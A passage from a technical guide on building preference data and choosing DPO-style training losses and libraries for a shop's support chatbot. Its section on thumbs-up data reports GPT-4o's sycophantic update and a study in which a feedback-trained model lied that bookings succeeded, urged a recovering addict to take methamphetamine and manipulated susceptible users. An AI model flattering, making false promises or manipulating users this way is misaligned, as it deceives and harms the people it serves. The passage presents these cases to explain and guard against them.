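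GPT-4 also gave many answers identical scores. When the two answers in a pair are tied, the choice between them is arbitrary, so the pair is best left out. Some UltraFeedback prompts come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and training on them can inflate a model's score on that test.

Preference data made with proprietary models may also be subject to the vendors' terms. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. UltraFeedback includes both answers and ratings by GPT-4, and GPT-4o scored the Tulu 3 mixture. A permissive licence on the dataset does not cancel the vendor's terms. It is unclear whether those terms bind someone who only downloaded the data, or whether a shop's support bot competes with ChatGPT. It is similarly unclear whether Llama's naming rule applies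 to models trained on the Tulu 3 mixture, since Llama models wrote some of its answers.

A company that wants to avoid these questions can use HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3, which Nvidia built using answers from models with permissive terms. The company can also make its own preference pairs, using an open-weight model licensed under Apache 2.0 to judge the answers.

### Making pairs from the model's own answers

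The best prompts are real customer messages. Each one should include everything the bot will receive in use: the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and any retrieved policy text. The team has to remove personal data, preferably by replacing names and order numbers with invented ones, because a bot trained on markers such as "[NAME]" may learn to write them to customers.

Djuhera and colleagues found that chosen answers tend to be better when the prompt is clearer. A shop should still keep some vague messages in its data, because customers will go on sending them and a preference pair can teach the bot to ask which order they mean.

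A few thousand prompts can noticeably change a model. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3 on pairs from 4,603 prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, rose from 12.7 to 20.9 percent. With 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, it reached 36.5 percent.

Next, the team samples several answers to each prompt from the model it will train. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) sampled two answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the word choice is) and used a small ranking model to pick the better one. Sampling four or more answers makes it more likely that at least one is good.

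Sampling more answers does not guarantee variety. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 models everyday questions and sampled four answers at a time. They looked for answers that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief, and for answers that put economic and physical security first. Even at a high temperature, an average of only 15 percent of the sets included an answer reflecting traditional values, and 30 percent included one prioritizing security. When they instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values in one go, the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

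The same approach should work for tone, although Zhang and colleagues tested only values. The shop could ask its model for four replies to the broken-headphones complaint that differ in length and warmth. The prompt in the preference pair should contain only the bot's usual instructions and the customer's message. It should leave out the request for variety, because that request won't be there when customers use the bot.

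Someone then has to score the answers against a short written standard, for example that a reply should solve the problem, follow the returns policy and stay under 80 words unless the customer asks for detail. At a minute per comparison, a support worker can label 2,000 pairs in about 33 hours. An LLM judge is faster, but it may favor length, lists or text that resembles its own. To check for this, the team can have people label a few hundred pairs first and measure how often the judge's labels match theirs. The team should also run the judge on each pair in both orders and drop the pairs where the verdict changes.

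The best answer becomes the chosen one if the shop would be happy to send it. If none of the answers is good enough, a worker can edit the best one, then use the edited version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The two then differ only in what the worker changed, so the model can learn more precisely what was wrong. If all the answers are equally good, the team can leave the prompt out because the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

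### How good the chosen answer has to be

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than that of the rejected one. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. With the worst answer always as the rejected one, improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. When they instead kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 percent.

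The researchers also compared the effect of the chosen answer's quality with the effect of the quality gap between the two answers. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same. Pairs with a wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points more than pairs with a narrow one, but their chosen answers were also somewhat better. When only the rejected answers changed, the wider gap added just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

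Geng and colleagues started from the same checkpoint but reached a different conclusion. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning the difference between two answers even if it could already write answers as good as the better one. They generated the chosen answers with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was about as capable as the model in training, and the rejected answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter version. They did not use a judge to check the answers. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tulu 3 pairs, whose chosen answers were much stronger, raised it to 63.0.

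In a smaller experiment, researchers trained a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer. Every chosen answer had three headings and every rejected one had two. SFT on the chosen answers reduced the model's average to 4.4, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 81, with nearly every word made a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, but the pairs gave no upper limit. Similarly, a shop whose chosen replies are always slightly more apologetic than the rejected ones could end up with a bot that apologises in every sentence.

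Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap between chosen and rejected answers reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers brought little further gain once they were as good as those of the model being trained. Two datasets made the model worse. Their chosen answers came from the largest Qwen model and their rejected ones from the next two sizes down. Even the rejected answers were much better than what the model could write, so DPO was probably teaching it to avoid good answers.

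The two studies disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answer had a large effect on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers. The same changes usually moved scores on their mathematics and instruction-following tests by only a point or two, and Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests of this kind. Both studies found that making the rejected answer worse helps only up to a point. If users will judge a chatbot's whole replies, it makes sense to put the effort into the chosen answer and pair it with one that is clearly worse but that the bot might still write.

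### When style gives the label away

Pairing answers from one large model with answers from one small model can fail to improve the model trained on them, a problem Geng and colleagues did not encounter. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts from a dataset with answers from many models, but replaced the answers with those of a single larger and a single smaller model. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.80 points on average over four benchmarks when trained on the original data. With the replacement pairs it lost 0.14 points, averaged over several choices of the two models.

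They attribute this to style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent. In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of the pairs, only the chosen answer has bullets. In another 38 percent, both answers have them or neither does. Someone who always picked the answer with bullets, and guessed when there was no difference, would be right 56 + 19 = 75 percent of the time without reading a word. In general, if a feature appears in a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of the chosen answers and *p*<sub>r</sub> of the rejected ones, and the two models write independently, it predicts the label with accuracy

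½ + ½ |*p*<sub>c</sub> − *p*<sub>r</sub>|

DPO can teach the model the same shortcut, so that it learns to write bullets instead of better answers. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because every batch has the same bias. Averaging bullet use over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullets in instructions and fewer in apologies, the two differences may cancel out, but the fine-tuned model can still learn a separate shortcut for each kind of question.

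Curci and colleagues found that using more models to write the answers reduced the damage for most of the models they trained, even without a judge. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Geng and colleagues, who used a fixed pair of models and got good results on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 checkpoint and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint. Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller or older models, which may partly explain the difference. The Allen Institute's mix of size-based and judged pairs in Dolci is a reasonable precaution.

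A small team can run into this problem without using the method. A common shortcut is to take all the chosen answers from a strong commercial model and all the rejected ones from the team's own model. The bot may then learn to copy the commercial model's layout and phrasing. If both answers come from the same model, they share its stylistic habits, so style can affect the label only through the judge's own taste.

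### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Preference pairs are on-policy if the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy if other models or people did. On-policy pairs contain mistakes the model actually makes. Off-policy pairs can penalise mistakes it would never make, but can also contain good answers it would rarely produce.

Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy data into their UltraFeedback pairs. When the chosen answers were good, making 10 percent of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 percent, and 20 percent did no better. When the chosen answers were poor, the gain was only about 2 points. TruthfulQA scores fell slightly when the chosen answers were good, from 58.6 to 56.7. The team did not try larger shares because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

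Their experiments are therefore compatible with using answers from other sources, which a team needs when its own model rarely gives a good one. Pan and colleagues also showed that if the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current model, DPO behaves almost like SFT on the chosen answers. In their test, DPO scored 37.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and continued SFT scored 35.8 percent. A team with a few thousand excellent replies from its support staff could start with SFT, which is simpler, and then make on-policy pairs with the improved model.

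*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited data, the model that DPO produces depends on which answers people were given to compare. The only exception is when people's choices behave as if every answer had one fixed score, which real preferences rarely do. For example, if no reply in the data offers a replacement instead of a refund, the labels cannot show that customers would have preferred a replacement. Training also changes the answers the model writes, so the old pairs gradually stop being on-policy. Some developers therefore repeat the sampling and training in several rounds.

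### Why thumbs-up data rewards flattery

A chatbot already in use may collect thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click rates a single answer, with no second answer to the same message for comparison. A variant of DPO called KTO can train on such single ratings. The larger problem is that the clicks may not reliably measure how good the answers are.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund 45 days after a purchase, but the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. A bot that politely refuses is right but will probably get a thumbs-down. If it promises an exception instead, it gets a thumbs-up, because the customer clicks before finding out that the refund will never arrive. Training on these clicks would teach the bot to make promises the shop won't keep. A support worker who knows the policy would mark the refusal as the better reply.

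OpenAI ran into this problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

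In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with KTO over repeated rounds, using ratings from simulated users played by another language model. In a booking setting, the model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In a therapy setting, it encouraged a user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

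When only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An average over all users, or a small sample of conversations, could easily miss this. Adding safety examples and filtering the training conversations with an LLM judge sometimes helped, but in other cases the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real customers.

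Clicks are still useful for finding conversations worth reading. The shop can take messages whose replies got a thumbs-down, sample new replies, and have its staff choose between them. It should do the same with some messages whose replies got a thumbs-up, because it will find the false promises there.

### A check on 200 pairs

Before training, a team can spend a day or two checking 200 randomly chosen pairs. If a defect affects 2 percent of the dataset, a sample of that size has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one example. The numerical limits below are rules of thumb.

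1. Hide the labels, shuffle the order of the answers, and have two people who know the job choose independently. If they agree with each other but contradict the recorded label in more than 40 pairs, relabel the dataset. If they often disagree with each other, the written standard is too vague.
2. Count how often the chosen answer is the longer one. Chance alone would rarely give more than 114 out of 200. If the count is higher and length is not what the team wants to teach, remove the pairs with the largest length differences.
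3. Do the same for bullet points, apologies, exclamation marks and stock opening phrases, both overall and separately for each common type of question.
4. Check every fact and promise in the chosen answers against current policy. Preference training will reinforce a confident mistake as readily as a correct answer.
5. Ask whether the shop would send each chosen answer as it stands, and whether the model in training might plausibly write the rejected one.
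6. Count the pairs in which a refusal beats an answer, and those in which an answer beats a refusal. The dataset needs both kinds.
7. Look for answers that stop in mid-sentence, near-identical answers, repeated prompts, and prompts that also appear in the team's tests.
8. Search for personal data, and record which model or person wrote each answer, which one judged it, and under what terms.

A failed check usually points to a fault in how the team made the pairs, so correcting the 200 examples is not enough. The team should fix the cause, rebuild the dataset and draw a new sample.

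## How the DPO loss works and how its variants differ

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The DPO loss depends on how much training has changed the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and on one setting, beta. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants, most of which change a line or two of the formula.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

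DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let r(x, y) be the reward. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy writes *y* in reply to *x*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) the same probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π<sub>ref</sub>) over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. Beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty for moving apart. All logarithms here are natural.

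PPO searches for this policy by trial and error, but the best policy also has an exact formula. To find it, put both terms into one average and divide by −β. Maximizing the objective is then the same as minimizing the average, over the policy's answers, of

log [ π(y | x) / ( π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) × e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup> ) ]

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer times a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to 1 over all possible answers, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x), fixes that. The expression then becomes the KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled probabilities, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

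π<sub>opt</sub>(y | x) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) × e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup> / Z(x)

Suppose the shop's bot could give only two replies to the broken-headphones complaint. The reference model offers the refund 20 percent of the time and points to the terms and conditions 80 percent of the time. The refund reply has a reward of 1 and the other reply has a reward of 0. With a beta of 1, the best policy offers the refund 40 percent of the time. With a beta of 0.5 it offers the refund 65 percent of the time, and with 0.1 almost always.

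A real model can't use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>250</sup> answers of 50 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π<sub>opt</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

They then put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. In that model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

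P(first preferred to second) = σ(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

A reward difference of 0 gives a 50 percent probability that the first answer is preferred to the second, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Both answers in a preference pair reply to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels when their rewards are subtracted.

The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this policy assigns to the recorded choice, averaged over all pairs. With y<sub>c</sub> for the chosen answer and y<sub>r</sub> for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

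L = −log σ( β log [ π(y<sub>c</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>c</sub> | x) ] − β log [ π(y<sub>r</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>r</sub> | x) ] )

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an answer's implicit reward, and the difference between them is the margin.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this shortcut loses very little generality. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent in this sense to one that a policy can express in this form.

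DPO matches RLHF exactly only for the ideal solution, and only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert also points out that, in practice, DPO's dataset and beta together fix how far the policy should end up from the reference model. Reinforcement learning instead keeps measuring the drift on newly generated answers, and some systems use those measurements to adjust the penalty during the run.

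### What each part of the gradient does

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β × σ(reward of rejected − reward of chosen) × [ ∇ log π(y<sub>c</sub> | x) − ∇ log π(y<sub>r</sub> | x) ]

where the rewards are the implicit ones. The part in square brackets makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

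The middle factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, rises towards 1 if the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and falls towards 0 once the margin is large, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate. But a pair with swapped labels keeps a high weight if the policy ranks its answers sensibly, because the loss counts that ranking as wrong.

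Beta appears twice in the gradient, as a multiplier at the front and inside the weight on each preference pair. Its effect on the weight matters more, because common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the size of each step, which limits the effect of the multiplier.

### One pair worked through

Suppose the two models give the answers in a pair the following log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
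|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −110 |
| Policy after training | −125 | −135 |
| Change | −5 | −25 |
| Implicit reward, beta 0.1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Implicit reward, beta 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. This is true of every pair, even one like this, where the reference model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected answer.

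With a beta of 0.1, the margin after training is −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2. The loss has fallen to 0.127 even though the log-probability of the chosen answer has dropped by 5, which makes the policy e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times less likely to write it. The loss fell because the rejected answer became about 72 billion times less likely.

A policy that had raised the chosen answer by 10 and lowered the rejected one by 10 would have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the gap of 20. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in TRL, explains that DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. The lost probability goes to text in neither answer, an effect called likelihood displacement.

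With a beta of 0.01, the same two models give a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598. The weight in the gradient is still 0.45, close to its starting value, whereas with a beta of 0.1 it has dropped to 0.12. Training therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart, and the gap would have to reach 200 before the loss fell to 0.127. This is why a lower beta lets the policy move further from the reference model. Losses from runs with different betas can't be compared, because the same policy has a loss of 0.598 with a beta of 0.01 and 0.127 with a beta of 0.1.

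### Summed and length-normalized losses

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If training lowers each token's log-probability by 0.05, the total falls by 2 for a 40-token answer and by 20 for a 400-token answer. Long answers can therefore dominate the margin, which may train the model to write longer ones.

Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's change in log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer. Tulu 3 used this version, and TRL offers it as "sigmoid_norm". Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) state in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the original DPO loss does not normalize by length, so a paper that calls DPO length-normalized is describing this version.

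The two versions need very different betas. Suppose both answers in the worked pair have 50 tokens. The changes per token are −0.1 and −0.5, so the gap is 0.4 instead of 20. A beta of 0.1 would give a margin of only 0.04 and a loss of 0.673, as if the policy had learned almost nothing. A beta of 5 brings the margin back to 2.

In general, multiplying the summed beta by the average answer length gives a comparable normalized beta. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this conversion in their analysis but warn that matching the betas does not mean the policy stays equally close to the reference model. The match also fails when the two answers in a pair differ in length. If the chosen answer had 40 tokens and the rejected one 60, the normalized margin at a beta of 5 would be about 1.5, while the summed margin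 at 0.1 would still be 2.

There is little evidence that length normalization helps by itself. Khorasani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on HelpSteer3 with a loss that requires a larger margin when annotators had a stronger preference. A reward model rated its answers above those of plain DPO on 54.8 percent of 800 prompts. With length normalization added, the figure was 56.6 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

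### IPO and the size of the margin

Most datasets have only one label per pair, which the DPO loss treats as if everyone would make the same choice. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and continued training will keep widening the margin whatever the value of beta. If the dataset recorded split votes on a pair, the loss would be lowest at the margin that matched the split.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) was a response to this kind of overfitting, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). It replaces the logarithm with a squared error:

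L = ( gap in log-probability changes − 1/(2β) )<sup>2</sup>

In IPO, beta sets a target for the gap between the two answers. A beta of 0.1 gives a target of 5, so IPO would shrink the worked pair's gap of 20. IPO uses the same pairs as DPO, and the user still has one setting to choose. But a beta that worked with DPO may be a poor choice for IPO, because it has a different meaning.

### KTO for single ratings

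Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is the variant that can train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO has no second answer for comparison, so it compares each answer's implicit reward with an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model on average. The loss falls when a good answer's implicit reward rises above that estimate or a bad answer's drops below it. The effect levels off in both directions, so an answer whose implicit reward strongly contradicts its label has little influence on training. This gives some protection against labels from stray clicks, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples.

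KTO still needs a reference model and a beta. It also has two weights, one for each kind of label, as *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes. If a shop has 9,000 thumbs-up clicks and 1,000 thumbs-down clicks, weighting the thumbs-down examples nine times as heavily gives both groups equal influence, but no weighting can correct thumbs-up clicks on replies that make false promises.

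### ORPO and SimPO without a reference model

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage and does not use a reference model. Its loss is the usual SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a term that compares the odds of the two answers, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). If the policy gives the chosen answer's tokens an average probability of 0.5 and the rejected answer's 0.2, the odds are 1 and 0.25. The ratio of the odds is 4, so the comparison term is −log σ(log 4), or 0.22. The user must set this term's weight.

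ORPO's single stage is a weakness. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with and without a separate SFT stage and measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The original ORPO, which starts from the base model, reached 14.8 percent. When they ran SFT first and then used only ORPO's comparison term, it reached 24.1 percent, about the same as DPO's 23.4 percent. In a separate test of eight losses, SFT on only 5 to 10 percent of a set of about 208,000 dialogues gave at least 95 percent of the score from the full set.

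Simple preference optimization (SimPO) keeps the separate SFT stage but drops the reference model. An answer's score is its average log-probability per token under the policy, multiplied by beta, and the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's by a target margin, gamma (γ):

L = −log σ( β × average log π(y<sub>c</sub> | x) − β × average log π(y<sub>r</sub> | x) − γ )

Length-normalized DPO has the same form as SimPO, except that it uses the reference model's gap between the two answers, which varies from pair to pair, where SimPO uses the constant γ. In the worked pair, DPO counts the whole change from the reference model favoring the rejected answer to the policy favoring the chosen one, while SimPO counts only how much the policy now favors the chosen answer.

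Omitting the reference model saves less memory than it may appear to. The reference model never changes, so the software can compute its log-probabilities once before training and then unload it. Lambert estimates that this cuts DPO's peak memory by about half. With LoRA, the frozen original weights can serve as the reference model, so there is no second copy to remove.

SimPO's two settings, beta and gamma, are hard to choose because changing one alters the effect of the other. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several values of gamma on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. On pairs whose answers were close in quality, raising gamma from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49 to 3 percent. On pairs that were further apart, where they also used a higher beta, the same change made almost no difference.

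Their own loss, ξ-DPO, replaces both settings with one. It divides the difference between the two average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum, giving a ratio between −1 and 1. For the worked pair at 50 tokens per answer, the ratio moves from −0.04 to 0.04. Training raises each pair's ratio to a target, ξ, and then barely raises it further.

The user can calculate the target before training by running the starting model over the dataset. Fan and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile of the ratios if a strong reward model chose the pairs, and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. The loss must stop acting on a pair once it reaches the target. When it instead pulled pairs back after they had passed the target, as IPO does, the length-corrected win rate of one Llama model fell from 57.5 to 21.7 percent.

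### Losses for noisy labels

Two further variants assume that a known share of the labels, ε, is reversed. Conservative DPO treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε. With an ε of 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, and rises at larger margins. The worked pair has a margin of 2, so training on it would be nearly finished.

Robust DPO instead corrects the loss so that the effects of swapped labels cancel out when averaged over many pairs. Unlike conservative DPO, it sets no upper limit on the margin. In TRL, the user selects the "robust" loss and enters the error rate, which must be below 0.5.

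A team can estimate ε from its check of 200 pairs. If two careful reviewers agree with each other but disagree with the recorded label on 20 pairs, 0.1 is a reasonable value. Both losses assume that the errors are random. If an LLM judge consistently prefers longer answers, its errors are systematic, and the team has to fix the labels.

### How the variants compare with DPO

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO. Fan and colleagues compared losses on four combinations of model and data. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The two Llama columns use the same model, but a stronger reward model chose the pairs for the second.

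| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, better pairs | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 48.7 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 51.9 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
| KTO | 38.3 | 41.4 | 19.4 | 61.7 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 36.5 | 24.0 | 56.2 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| ξ-DPO | 47.1 | 57.5 | 33.2 | 75.4 |

SimPO beats DPO in every column, but it keeps its lead without the length correction only on Mistral. On uncorrected scores, DPO is level with SimPO on the first Llama dataset and one to two points ahead on the second and on Gemma. Switching from DPO to SimPO added less than 4 points on Llama, while better preference pairs added nearly 12 points to DPO's score.

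Studies that tune every loss tend to find smaller differences. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six betas and four learning rates for each of eight losses. On a summarization task, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all won between 90 and 92 percent of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.0 with DPO, 19.1 with IPO, 20.9 with ORPO and 21.5 with SimPO, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The researchers conclude that no loss beats DPO after tuning, which slightly understates their results for SimPO and ORPO.

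They found a clearer difference between losses that compare the two answers and losses that raise or lower each answer's score separately. Models trained with the four losses that treat answers separately scored between 13.5 and 17.3 on the same test. The researchers suggest that these losses waste some of the training on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together. KTO, which they did not test, also treats answers separately, so a team that already has pairs has little reason to split them up for it.

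Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on its own answers to school mathematics problems. On a test of similar problems, DPO averaged 49.8 percent and the best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9 percent. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. Since even a four-point gain was not significant, the experiment could have missed smaller differences, so it is weak evidence that the losses are equally good.

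SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, scoring 38.2 percent. Its low score may be due to the beta setting, since Li used 0.1, whereas Fan and colleagues used 2 and 10 in their tests of gamma. With 7 billion parameters and beta still at 0.1, SimPO scored 85.8 percent and DPO 83.9 percent. A software fault made repeated runs at that size identical, so it is impossible to tell whether this difference is due to chance.

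Two other studies give little reason to abandon DPO. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google, 2025) compared 17 algorithms with equal tuning budgets, in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter model. DPO and IPO were among the best, although the version of DPO it tested collected new preferences during training. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), IPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews in a particular customer's style, and in several cases did noticeably worse.

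Even within one study, the winner can depend on the test. In experiments by Khorasani and colleagues, a reward model scored SimPO's answers higher than DPO's on 58.9 percent of 800 prompts. On AlpacaEval, with a GPT model as judge, SimPO's length-corrected win rate was 15.3 percent and DPO's was 16.4 percent. Another variant, which adjusts beta during training, won 8.7 percent of its comparisons with DPO and wrote answers more than twice as long. The researchers had not fully retuned the existing methods, so these figures show what can happen when a team switches to a new loss but keeps someone else's settings.

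Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data, and most of these results support him. A team with ordinary preference pairs should start with DPO and spend its first few runs tuning the learning rate and beta. SimPO seems the best variant to try next, provided the team has the resources to tune both of its settings and checks the result on its own customers' questions.

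## What the standard libraries provide and what their defaults decide

Few teams need to program DPO themselves, because free libraries and paid services can turn a file of preference pairs into a tuned model with a few lines of code. The code is short because these tools supply defaults for dozens of settings, some of which suit a demonstration better than a working chatbot.

### TRL and the libraries around it

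TRL is the main free library for preference training. When Hugging Face released version 1.0 on 31 March 2026, it reported that the library had more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month. The number of users is much smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

With version 1.0 of its TRL library, Hugging Face promised to hold changes that would break users' programs until the next major version. The promise covers only the stable part of the library, and the rest is experimental. KTO's trainer, the component that runs the method, has since moved to the stable part, according to the *TRL* download page for version 1.11.

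IPO, robust DPO and length-normalized DPO are options within Hugging Face's stable DPO trainer. ORPO and SimPO are experimental, so Hugging Face may change or remove them in any release without notice. It released version 1.12 while the page for version 1.11 was still in use, so a team should record the exact version it trained with and keep using it until the project ends.

Three other popular tools run on TRL's code. With Axolotl, the user describes the training run in a configuration file instead of writing a program. Axolotl's *RLHF (Beta)* warns that many of its preference-training features are incomplete. LLaMA-Factory runs from a single script and uses TRL for DPO, KTO and ORPO.

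Unsloth replaces the slowest computations with faster ones. Hugging Face says it is up to twice as fast and uses up to 70 percent less GPU memory. *torchtune* (Obozov, Griot and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller advantage over Axolotl for SFT with LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Unsloth used 16.8 gigabytes of memory, 40 percent less than Axolotl's 27.9, and was 14 percent faster.

These tools share TRL's code, so a fault in TRL can affect all of them. Agreement between a run in Axolotl and one in LLaMA-Factory is therefore weak evidence that the underlying DPO code is correct.

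torchtune, from the developers of PyTorch, does not depend on TRL. One of its developers, ebsmothers, in *The future of torchtune*, announced in 2025 that the team was ending active development and would make only critical fixes for the rest of that year. People were still downloading it about 371,000 times a month in March 2026, eleven months after its last release. The newest models that Obozov and colleagues list as supported are Llama 4 and Qwen 3, so a new project has little reason to choose it.

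### Hosted services

A hosted service also supplies the GPUs. On Together AI, the customer uploads a file with one preference pair per line and names a model. Together AI's *Create job* gives default values for most other settings, and the service uses LoRA unless the customer asks for full fine-tuning. It can send the finished model to the customer's Hugging Face account, so the customer still has a copy if the service closes, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service is doing.

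Amazon's SageMaker leaves more to the customer. It requires values for the number of epochs, the batch size, the learning rate, the maximum length and the random seed, and presets the settings it does not list. This makes it harder to start a run without thinking about the required values, although many customers will probably copy them from Amazon's example.

Thinking Machines' Tinker service runs the computations on its own GPUs while the customer's program controls the training loop. Hugging Face's comparison of libraries lists Tinker as having no preference training, because the service itself offers only basic operations. But Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes a ready-made program that uses those operations for preference training, with the HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback datasets built in.

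Microsoft (2026) published a sample program for DPO on its Foundry service. The program uploads separate files of training and validation pairs and uses the same job format as OpenAI's service. Before paying for a run on any service, a team should check that it offers an open-weight model and lets customers download the fine-tuned version.

### What the team still has to supply

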